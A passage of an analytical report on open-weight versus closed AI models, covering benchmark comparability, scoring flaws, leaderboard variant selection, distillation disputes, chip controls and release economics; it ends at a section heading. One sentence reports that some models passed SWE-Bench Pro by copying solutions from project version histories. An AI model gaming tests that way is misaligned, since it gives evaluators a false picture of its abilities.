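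A table can also combine scores from different testers. Amazon claims first place among open-weight models for Ergo on FrontierSWE v2, but Ergo's 31.5 is from Amazon's own run and GLM-5.3's 30.2 is from the leaderboard. A 1.3-point lead across two set-ups is too small to support a ranking. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of professional work, every score comes from the independent leaderboard. The open models Kimi and Ergo scored 73.3 and 70.0, ahead of the closed model Opus 5.5 at 69.5 but behind Fable 5.2, also closed, at 76.4. So the evidence that open models can match some current closed ones doesn't come only from Amazon's runs.

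### Whether the harness was the same

A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by acting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to how the harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise older material instead of deleting it, the same model scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as many output tokens.

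GPT-6 Astra's scores differ even more. On ARC Prize's semi-private games, its best result was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own memory features. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

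News coverage often compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW had printed that comparison too, but its correction, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the leaderboard will include, with clear labels, both results from develop
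-recommended set-ups and results from a common set-up. The first kind helps people choose a product, and the second helps them judge which model is more capable. Either comparison is fair, but it is unfair to compare a closed model in a tailored harness with an open model in a generic one. Testers have more freedom with open-weight models, because anyone running the model can store all of its reasoning and return it on the next turn. Several closed models return their reasoning encrypted or not at all, so testers depend on features in the developer's interface.

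Closed models are also harder to compare because a closed product may contain hidden instructions, filters or a web search around the model, and its developer can change any of these (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*). On a test of recognising prime numbers, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the measurement. A tester who has downloaded a model's weights can at least be sure of running the same model again.

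A limit on how long a model may work can change the result of a comparison. In the CTI-REALM benchmark, an agent reads a report on a cyberattack, searches a store of computer logs for traces of it and writes a rule to detect it. Three Claude models took the top places in the first results, published in *CTI-REALM* (2026). *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) then tested 19 open-weight and seven closed models on the benchmark's 50 tasks. If an agent hasn't finished a task after 70 messages, the benchmark stops it and gives it zero for the whole task, including the steps it completed. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the limit on 12 tasks. With 250 messages it finished them all, and its average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.51 to 0.62.

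At 70 messages, the best open model led the best closed one by 0.01, well within the margin of error. At 300 messages, the open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash scored highest, at 0.74, and cost $2 for all 50 tasks. Grok 4.6 scored 0.71 and cost $28, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 and cost $50.

### Whether the scoring is sound

A benchmark can mark correct answers wrong even when testers keep the questions private and run every model in the same harness. In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a description of a software bug, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as the exact function name "get_annotation".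 In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. If none of them can be solved honestly, the highest honest score is about 84%. A model might still pass them by remembering the original repair or by guessing what the tests check. RedMonk reports scores of about 88% for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 81% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best open model. That seven-point gap is 35 problems, so the faulty problems could account for all of it.

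In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a successor, the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, but by July it had withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the set is broken. Some faults raise scores because the tests check too little and accept incomplete repairs. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, but only about 70% are sound, so the models must be passing some of the broken ones.

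The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test, SWE-Bench Pro, because some models copied the solutions from the projects' version histories. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran all models in the same set-up when it adopted the test, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, but a common set-up doesn't fix faulty tasks.

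Faulty scoring can also favour open or proprietary models. In one step of CTI-REALM, agents must identify the attackers' techniques. The original scorer gives credit for correct identifiers anywhere in an agent's output, including its reasoning, and doesn't penalise wrong ones. Garg and colleagues scored only the techniques named in the rule the agent submitted. For another step, the original scorer checks that at least two database queries returned something. Garg and colleagues instead checked whether the agent had tested the query it submitted. They also ran the final queries, which the original scorer never does.

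| Step | Original scoring: open, closed | New scoring: open, closed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying techniques | 0.63, 0.43 | 0.63, 0.70 |
| Running and testing queries | 0.92, 0.80 | 0.84, 0.96 |
| Final query | 0.43, 0.50 | 0.57, 0.71 |
| Final detection rule | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.80, 0.88 |

These are medians for each group. Open models led on the first two steps under the original scoring method, but closed models lead under the second. The GPT-5.6 models gained most on identifying techniques. Their reasoning is returned encrypted, so the original scorer may have missed identifiers of the kind it could find in other models' reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5 returns no reasoning text and did well under both methods.

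The new scoring also weakens the headline result, GLM-5.3 Flash's lead over Opus 5. GLM-5.3 Flash beat Opus 5 by 0.12 on the original score for the final query. That score makes up half of the overall reward, so the difference contributes 0.06, slightly more than the entire lead. When the researchers ran the queries on the 36 tasks where the results could be compared, the two models scored 0.70 and 0.71.

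Garg and colleagues did not calculate a new overall reward, but they still conclude that the best open models match the best closed ones. Their data support this, since the best open model and the best closed model are within 0.04 of each other on each new measure. The medians describe typical models, and the open group includes small ones such as gpt-oss-20b. A buyer who can choose any model should care more about the best models in each group. On this task, the difference in price is much clearer than any difference in quality.

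### Whether the open model was served properly

Testers normally use a closed model through its developer's interface, but they may use an open-weight model through a host that runs it badly. The host can choose the wrong settings for picking the next token, or round the weights to fewer bits to save memory. Its software may mishandle the cache of intermediate results that the model uses in long answers. The host may also get the chat template wrong, which is the fixed format that marks where a message or a tool's output begins.

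Moonshot AI investigated after users reported odd benchmark scores for its Kimi K2 Thinking. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these scores to wrong sampling settings, but also reports a stark difference between outside hosts and Moonshot AI's own interface on one benchmark. Further tests showed that such differences were widespread. The host isn't always to blame. After an engineer traced failures in Kimi K2's tool use on vLLM, a popular program for running open models, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advised users to download versions of the model with updated chat templates.

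A tester can detect a bad host by sending it prompts for which the developer has published reference results. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* does this for tool use, comparing the host's tool calls and reasons for stopping with those from Moonshot's interface. Moonshot's newer verifier first checks that the host enforces the right settings, then tests for particular faults. A five-minute test of reading text in images catches gross errors in image handling, and a harder set of visual questions checks it more thoroughly. Competition mathematics problems require very long answers, which reveal cache errors and excessive rounding that short answers would hide. Separate tests cover tool calls and complete programming tasks. The full process takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

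Even rare errors in tool calls matter because agents make many calls. If a host corrupts one call in a hundred and each error causes the task to fail, an agent that makes 50 calls will succeed only about 60% of the time, even if the model makes no mistakes.

Moonshot AI competes with these hosts to sell access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to publicize their faults. A tester can avoid relying on the developer or a host by running the weights on rented processors, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the host's score is the relevant one for a customer who plans to use that host.

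### Whether the developer published only its best attempt

Suppose a developer enters ten versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes only the highest score. Each score depends partly on luck, so the highest is probably a lucky one. If N versions have the same true skill β and the scores β̂ are unbiased but noisy estimates of it, then

E[max(β̂1, …, β̂N)] > β for N ≥ 2

Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for Cohere, which had its own models on Chatbot Arena, examined this practice on the site. Chatbot Arena calculates its ratings by modeling the probability that a voter prefers model i to model j as σ(βi − βj), the same curve as in item response theory but with an opponent in place of a task. The researchers combined data on two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected 5,800 votes from the site in early 2025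 to identify unreleased models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants just before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten.

They then entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the difference between the identical copies is noise because their error ranges overlap. That is true, but publishing only the best score selects for noise that raises the score. If the reported range of about ±21 points is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points above its true level.

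How much a developer gains in practice from testing many variants is disputed. The study simulated the gain but reports it inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from ten in another. The operators object that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. The simulation is a poor guide to the size of the gain, but the operators' estimate covers only the part due to luck. A developer that tests many variants also learns which one voters prefer, and that advantage lasts, whether or not the model is any better at other work.

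Open developers have gamed the leaderboard too. After Llama 4's release, the site's operators said Meta had customised the listed version of the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick to please voters, according to Willison (2025). The operators then added the downloadable version.

The two sides agree more about the treatment of open models than the argument suggests. The operators complained that the researchers had put open models' share of votes at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. The study gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, for a total of 38.6%. The stronger complaint is that developers have unequal access to data. A developer that serves its own model on the site sees every prompt users send it, while one whose model runs on an outside host can request only 20% of the data.

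Arena's rules have since improved. Under its *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, LMArena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers can still test several variants and withdraw any of them, and LMArena removes unreleased models after sharing the results privately. Readers therefore can't find out how many failed attempts preceded a published score.

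The same thing can happen on a much smaller scale. Garg and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 Flash with a limit of 150 messages, then repeated the two unfinished tasks with a limit of 300, which gave a score of 0.74. A complete run at 300 scored 0.70, which would have put the model third. They report both results, but they ran each of the other leading models only once above the 150-message limit.

### A checklist, and a test both camps could accept

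Before relying on a comparison, readers can check who produced each score and whether that party sells one of the models. They can also check whether the questions were public before the models finished training, and whether the harness, reasoning effort and length limits matched or each model had its developer's recommended set-up. It helps to know whether anyone has audited the test, what an answer must contain to earn points, and how many variants and runs came before the published score. For an open model, readers also need to know which host served it and whether that host passed the developer's checks, and for a closed one, the version and date. A lead smaller than the difference between two runs of the same model is best treated as a tie.

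A developer can't credibly run a common test for its rivals. CAISI has the equipment and expertise, but Chinese developers have little reason to accept a US government office as referee. Among the organisations discussed here, ARC Prize comes closest to what is needed. It sells no AI system, restricts access to its questions and publishes costs and results from both harnesses, but its puzzle games are too narrow to serve as the common test. A non-profit that ran practical tasks in the same way would have a better chance of being accepted, especially if it published every attempt and let developers from both camps check the settings, but not the questions, before each run.

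The comparison would still be unequal in one way, because the tester can run open weights on machines with no outside connection but has to send its private questions to a closed developer's servers. The tester would need either an enforceable promise that the developer won't keep the questions or a new set for every round.

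## How open developers follow the frontier with less computing power

Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, but their developers train them with a small fraction of the computing power that closed frontier labs use. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, roughly 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5 and scored less than two points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), well within the margin of error.

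The ratio is uncertain because Epoch AI labels the figure for Kimi "likely" and the figure for GPT-5 "speculative". But company spending shows a gap of similar size. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers of open models, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), combined.

### How much general progress explains

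The computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, as developers find better designs, data and training methods. If it falls by a factor a each year, an 11-fold saving takes

t = ln 11 / ln a

years. The table tries four values of a. It also gives the saving that would have built up in the 173 days between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, which is a^(173/365), and the factor that remains when 11 is divided by that saving.

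| Yearly fall in computing needed (a) | Time for an 11-fold saving | Saving after 173 days | Factor left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.2 years | 1.7x | 6.5x |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 2.3x | 4.7x |
| 16x | 10 months | 3.7x | 3.0x |
| 60x | 7 months | 7.0x | 1.6x |

The cost of running models gives some support to the slowest rate. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked the cost of running open-weight models at a fixed benchmark score. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found that efficiency improved about 3x a year. Training efficiency may improve at a different rate, so this is only a rough guide.

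An estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, implies a much faster rate. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the institute estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs and, based on past trends, expects this to give them a lead of about 13 months. That implies the computing needed to match a given model falls about 13-fold a year (*a* ≈ 13). At that rate, an 11-fold saving would take 11 months, still twice as long as Moonshot needed.

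For another pair of models, more of the difference in computing remains unexplained. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 142.0 on the ECI. DeepSeek's updated R1, released 93 days later in May 2025, scored 142.2 with about 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighth as many. Even if the computing needed for a given score fell by a factor of 60 each year, it would fall by a factor of only 2.8 in 93 days, which leaves a factor of 2.9 to explain.

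There are two reasons not to take these remainders too literally. First, the calculation uses the amount of computing power the leader used, which may be far more than it needed. xAI's closed Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 86 times as many as Kimi K2.5, and scored slightly lower. Second, the value of a may include some copying, because Gundlach and colleagues count better training data and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as efficiency gains. A fast measured rate could therefore leave a small remainder even if followers benefited greatly from the leaders' work.

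### Cheaper designs and published methods

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights that each token passes through and D is the number of training tokens. A mixture-of-experts design reduces N, which in Ergo is a twentieth of the total number of weights. The fair comparison is with a conventional, "dense" model of equal quality, which would probably have fewer total weights than Ergo, so the real saving is less than twentyfold.

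Among open-weight models, Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models gave the best results for the money at moderate and high budgets, while dense models were better value at the lowest accuracy levels. They don't claim that the design causes the difference, because the mixture-of-experts models in their sample are often newer and may also have better training data.

DeepSeek has published other savings. Its multi-head latent attention stores a compressed record of the earlier text, so the model needs less memory as its answers get longer. Another method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same question and gives answer i, with reward r_i, the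 weight

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Earlier methods commonly used a second network to predict the reward, but GRPO does not.

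As Epoch AI points out, a better method narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. If both adopt it, an 11-fold gap in computing power remains. DeepSeek's methods are public, so OpenAI and Anthropic can use them too.

Epoch concludes that followers are unlikely to be inventing faster than the leaders, and notes that OpenAI and Google developed the modern language model and the reasoning model. Testing ideas takes chips, and AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. The leaders can run more of these and pay more for staff. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. However, a shortage of chips gives followers a reason to try risky ideas that save computing power, while a leader with a much larger training run loses more if an idea fails.

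Followers can also reconstruct methods that leaders keep secret. A small academic team knew only the broad design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, but built a similar program within seven months. It used perhaps half the computing power and scored 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI announced o1, several developers produced reasoning models within months. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took a tenth of the computing power used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. Once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, its rivals could commit resources to it with much less risk.

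Copying known methods saves open developers time and some failed experiments. A company that understood a new method the day it was released would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that much of the knowledge they need isn't available to copy.

### Reinforcement learning and the cost of practice

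American firms now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Reinforcement learning also requires environments, each of which contains a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and an automatic check of the result. For a programming task, the environment might include a faulty project and a set of tests that the repaired version must pass.

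Training a model on the hardest tasks takes a lot of computing power because the model learns little when it almost always fails. Under GRPO, if all eight answers in a group are wrong, they all get a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will produce a right answer in fewer than 1% of its groups. If it first learns from worked solutions and its success rate rises to 20%, about 83% of the groups will contain a right answer, so the same chips provide far more useful training. A developer that can get worked solutions from a stronger model therefore skips the most wasteful part of training.

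Followers may also pay less for training environments. ChinaTalk reports that leading labs pay a premium for the newest ones, which their makers often sell more widely and far more cheaply some months later. A lab that can accept the delay could get the same training material and spend the savings on something else.

Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can also easily train for a particular public benchmark by building environments that closely resemble its tasks.

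### Building on other open models

An open developer can start from another developer's weights, or train on its model's outputs, instead of repeating all the work. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) attributes faster iteration among Chinese labs to the country's open releases and collaboration. Some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

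Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, cites as an example Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines that learned from Moonshot's Kimi. Using Kimi was lawful, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit competitors from using their models' outputs in the same way. Sequoia says Western developers can still gain capabilities from American closed models indirectly, because Chinese developers allegedly extract those capabilities without permission and publish the resulting weights.

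Sharing helps weaker open developers catch up with the best one. It explains much less about how the leading open developer stays close to the frontier, because it has no stronger open model to learn from.

### What a student learns from a teacher

Distillation lets a trailing developer use the results of the leading labs' work without knowing their methods. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described it as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. The second model, called the student, learns to predict the answers of the first, called the teacher, just as it learned to predict text from the web.

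The term "distillation" originally referred only to training a student model on the teacher's full set of probabilities. If the teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 60% and "so" 30%, the student can learn both from a single example. A customer who receives only the text sees only the word that was chosen. Outsiders therefore need more examples than a company that distils its own model.

Still, open developers may not need many examples to distill a strong model into a smaller one. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. A student model with 32 billion active weights scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1. A student with only 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% on AIME and 33.8% on GPQA, so a small model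 evidently can't absorb everything a large one knows.

Much distillation is uncontroversial. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2026). Ai2 used distillation to build the open-source Olmo 3. The dispute is over companies that train competing models on the outputs of another developer's models, in violation of that developer's terms of service.

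### The accusations against Chinese developers

On 23 February 2026 (the date Fudan University gives), Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said they had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, which focused on programming agents. At 10,000 tokens each, even 10 million interactions would yield 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1.

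The later accusations are larger. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected over 180 million messages in five months, and it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. It also accused Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, and of getting Claude to write out reasoning that Anthropic normally hides. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a similar allegation by OpenAI, which counted 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users to extract reasoning in July. OpenAI said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded and that it wasn't sure a single actor was behind them all.

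Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, though Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says it distilled Anthropic's Fable. Several leading Chinese labs reject the broader claim that their progress comes mainly from copying. Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation is a standard technique, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

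Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind the counts. The counts measure how much data Anthropic believes the firms collected, not how much of it they trained on or what it added to their models. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, but this isn't conclusive evidence of distillation, since a model can pick up such phrases from web pages that quote a chatbot. Epoch mentions suggestions that Anthropic's own models have trained on DeepSeek's outputs. The volume and targeting that Anthropic describes make it likely that large-scale distillation took place, but determining its effect on the lag requires separate evidence.

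### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation makes up about 6.5 of the 13 months of lead that the American advantage in computing should provide. If each month of lead requires the same proportional increase in computing, making up half the lead from a 16-fold advantage is equivalent to a fourfold increase in computing (4 × 4 = 16). Epoch, using a different method, similarly judges that distillation could reduce the computing needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

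A fourfold saving from distillation could account for most of the unexplained gap for Kimi K2.5 if ordinary progress runs at 3x or 6x a year. It would reduce the unexplained factor from 6.5 to 1.6 at 3x, and from 4.7 to 1.2 at 6x. At 16x, it would explain more than the whole gap. Distillation and measured efficiency overlap, however, so their contributions can't be separated exactly.

The two estimates agree partly because they use the same evidence. Both draw on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, where the reduction in computing needed for a given score varies by subject. Epoch puts it at several-fold on the science questions and more than a hundredfold on one mathematics test. Epoch's other evidence is indirect. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of how Ai2 trained it. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5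 mini only 56% of the time, but mini does worse on some tests, particularly those that need a lot of factual knowledge.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington separately estimates that the lag of Chinese models could almost double without distillation, which would also mean that distillation accounts for nearly half of their catching up. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April, argues that distillation can improve models only so much and doesn't fully explain the Chinese labs' progress. These positions are compatible, since a company needs a strong model of its own and the skill to train it before a teacher model's answers are of much use.

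ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought distillation would let the company keep closing the gap with leading labs but hardly ever overtake them. Another report says he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. If ByteDance keeps pace with its Chinese rivals under the ban, distillation matters less than the estimates suggest.

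The leading developers are also trying to stop followers from distilling their models. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54% of the time and from GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2% of the time.

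Hiding a model's reasoning may do less to prevent copying than these numbers imply, because a student model can evidently learn well from visible outputs alone. OpenAI trained one student on a teacher model's exact reasoning and another on what ordinary users see, which includes answers, summaries and the teacher's actions. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that on programming and defensive security tasks, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it led only when both students could use the most computing that OpenAI tested, and it fell behind when they had less.

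Distillation is especially hard to prevent with programming agents. ChinaTalk notes that the agent edits the files and runs the tests on the customer's own computer, so the developer has to reveal each action. A follower can record these actions, check the finished code automatically, and then continue with its own reinforcement learning. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. To stop distillation completely, a developer would have to stop selling its best model to most customers.

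### What could widen the lag

Chips are the most immediate constraint on Chinese open developers. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and announced further limits on 16 November. It has also tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a report that Zhipu AI has delayed releases as a result.

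Chinese chips can't yet make up for the computing power lost to export rules. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform up to 50 quadrillion. The gap in memory speed is smaller, at 4 terabytes a second against about 20. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate text, so the Huawei chip should be less of a handicap for generating practice attempts than for the calculations in initial training. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, which means moving away from Nvidia's well-established programming tools.

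The lag grows more slowly than the gap in computing power. On the Institute for Progress's figures, a 16-fold gap (four doublings) corresponds to a lag of 13 months, so each further doubling adds a little over three months, before counting any catching up through distillation. Heim argues in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that chip controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. A developer short of chips can concentrate them on one flagship model, leaving fewer for running experiments and serving customers. That may protect the next release but weaken the one after it.

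Chip controls don't apply to American open developers. Amazon has plenty of computing power, yet its Ergo model trails Kimi K3.1 Pro on most broad measures. More chips for American developers would therefore help open models only if those developers also had comparable skill and training data, and chose to publish strong models.

Past evidence suggests that secrecy about methods is a weaker threat. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning and published little about its training, but rivals reproduced the approach within months. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and competitors can see from a new product what is possible. But a method that depends on thousands of costly environments would be harder to reproduce than one rivals can guess from a short description. The leaders could publish the idea behind such a method and still keep most of its value.

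Leading developers could also delay releasing their best models, so followers would have to wait longer to learn from them and to see what they need to match. ChinaTalk argues that if distillation and similar borrowing are worth six months of progress, a six-month delay in American releases would deprive Chinese labs of roughly six months of new models to learn from. The gap between released models might not grow, because the leaders' releases would slow down too, but the leaders' unreleased models would move further ahead. The main obstacle is that a company that withholds its best model gives up revenue it needs for the next one, and it can't be sure that its closed competitors will withhold theirs.

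Open developers also have a harder time learning from customers. Fireworks, a host for open-weight models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, by Cloutier and colleagues' count. That is twice what OpenAI's interface handled at the end of March. The requests go to the host, so the developers of those models can't see which tasks fail. A closed developer sees how its own model is used and, where its terms allow, can turn failures into training tasks. Open developers can partly make up for this by selling access themselves, as Moonshot does. Training data is also sold on a grey market in China, where some resellers of access to Claude sell their users' prompts and the model's answers. We can only guess how many months all this adds to or takes off open developers' lag.

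AI systems that speed up AI research could affect the competition between open and closed developers more than any of these. The leading labs have the strongest models first and the most chips to run them on. In April, Epoch judged the gains from using AI in research to be perhaps noticeable but not transformative, and expected them to grow within a few years.

The lag in months would reflect this only slowly. Suppose that open models are six months behind and that AI tools make the leaders' research 1.5 times as fast, while the followers continue at the old speed. After a year, the leaders have made 18 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the followers have made 12. The capability gap has doubled from six months' worth of progress to 12, but the measured lag has risen only from six months to eight, because the leaders passed the followers' current level eight months earlier.

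Followers would benefit from AI tools too, including those they rent from the leaders. Faster programming also doesn't supply the chips needed for experiments, and any new methods could spread as earlier ones did. The threat to followers is greatest if the leaders keep their best research systems to themselves, because the leaders would then progress faster and followers would have fewer chances to copy them.

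### How to recognise a growing lag

The lag always grows between open releases, so its low points are the most informative. The lag is stable if open models keep returning to three or four months behind on the day of each major open release, and it is growing if successive low points rise on the same set of private tests. The score gap is also worth tracking, because a faster frontier would show up there sooner than in the lag.

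Changes in training computing would give an earlier warning that the lag is about to grow. In Epoch's estimates, the leading open-weight models from May 2025 to January 2026 all took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, while their best ECI score rose from 142 to 148, so open developers were getting much more from nearly the same amount of computing. If scores stop rising at that level of computing and the chips for larger runs aren't available, the lag will grow even if the next few releases look competitive.

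The open models of 2027 will be the first real test of the new defences against distillation, because developers probably did most of the training for the autumn 2026 models before the defences took effect. Tighter chip rules arrived at almost the same time, so if Chinese models fall further behind, the lag alone won't show which change caused it. Comparing progress across subjects could help. Chinese labs appear to have relied on distillation most for agentic programming, so the defences should slow their progress there first. A shortage of chips should slow progress more evenly and leave American open developers such as Amazon unaffected.

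## Who pays for open models, and whether they will go on releasing them

A developer that follows the leading labs with a tenth of their computing power still spends heavily on each model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects estimates of OpenAI's training costs: about $43,000 for GPT-2, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and roughly $500 million for GPT-4.5. Open developers spend less, but the best-known figure, under $6 million for DeepSeek-R1, understates the cost because it covers only rented processor time for the final training run of the underlying model, not staff or earlier experiments.

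Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a hosting company that paid nothing for training can sell access at little more than the cost of running the model. If the developer adds its training costs to its price, it risks losing customers to that host. It therefore has to fund its next model from another product, from investors or the state, or from customers who have some reason to buy from the original developer.

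### A release decision in numbers

Suppose firm A has trained a good model and firm B sells a better, closed one. A will earn more by publishing its weights if

C + rM + I > S

where S is the profit on model sales that A loses to hosts, and C is the extra profit that release brings to A's other products, such as cloud computing. M is the margin that B loses when customers can get A's model cheaply, and r is the fraction of that loss that ends up benefiting A. I is the value to A of improvements that outsiders make. The cost of training doesn't appear because A has already paid it.

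The table gives invented figures for three versions of firm A, in millions of dollars over the model's life.

| | Cloud company | Company that sells only models | Cloud company with a much better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on model sales if closed | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Profit on model sales if open | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Lost sales (S) | 150 | 150 | 450 |
| Extra profit on other products (C) | 120 | 0 | 200 |
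| Benefit from B's lost margin (rM) | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Outside improvements (I) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gain from release | +30 | −90 | −150 |

The first company should publish its model, but the second should not. The third should also keep its model closed, even though it owns a cloud, because the model would sell so well.

Company A earns $230 million in total if it publishes its model and $200 million if it doesn't. If training costs $220 million, the company makes money only by publishing. If training costs $300 million, it should still publish a model it has already trained, but it has no reason to train the next one. High training costs therefore give a company a reason to stop training altogether, whereas strong sales give it a reason only to stop publishing.

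### What formal models of the choice predict

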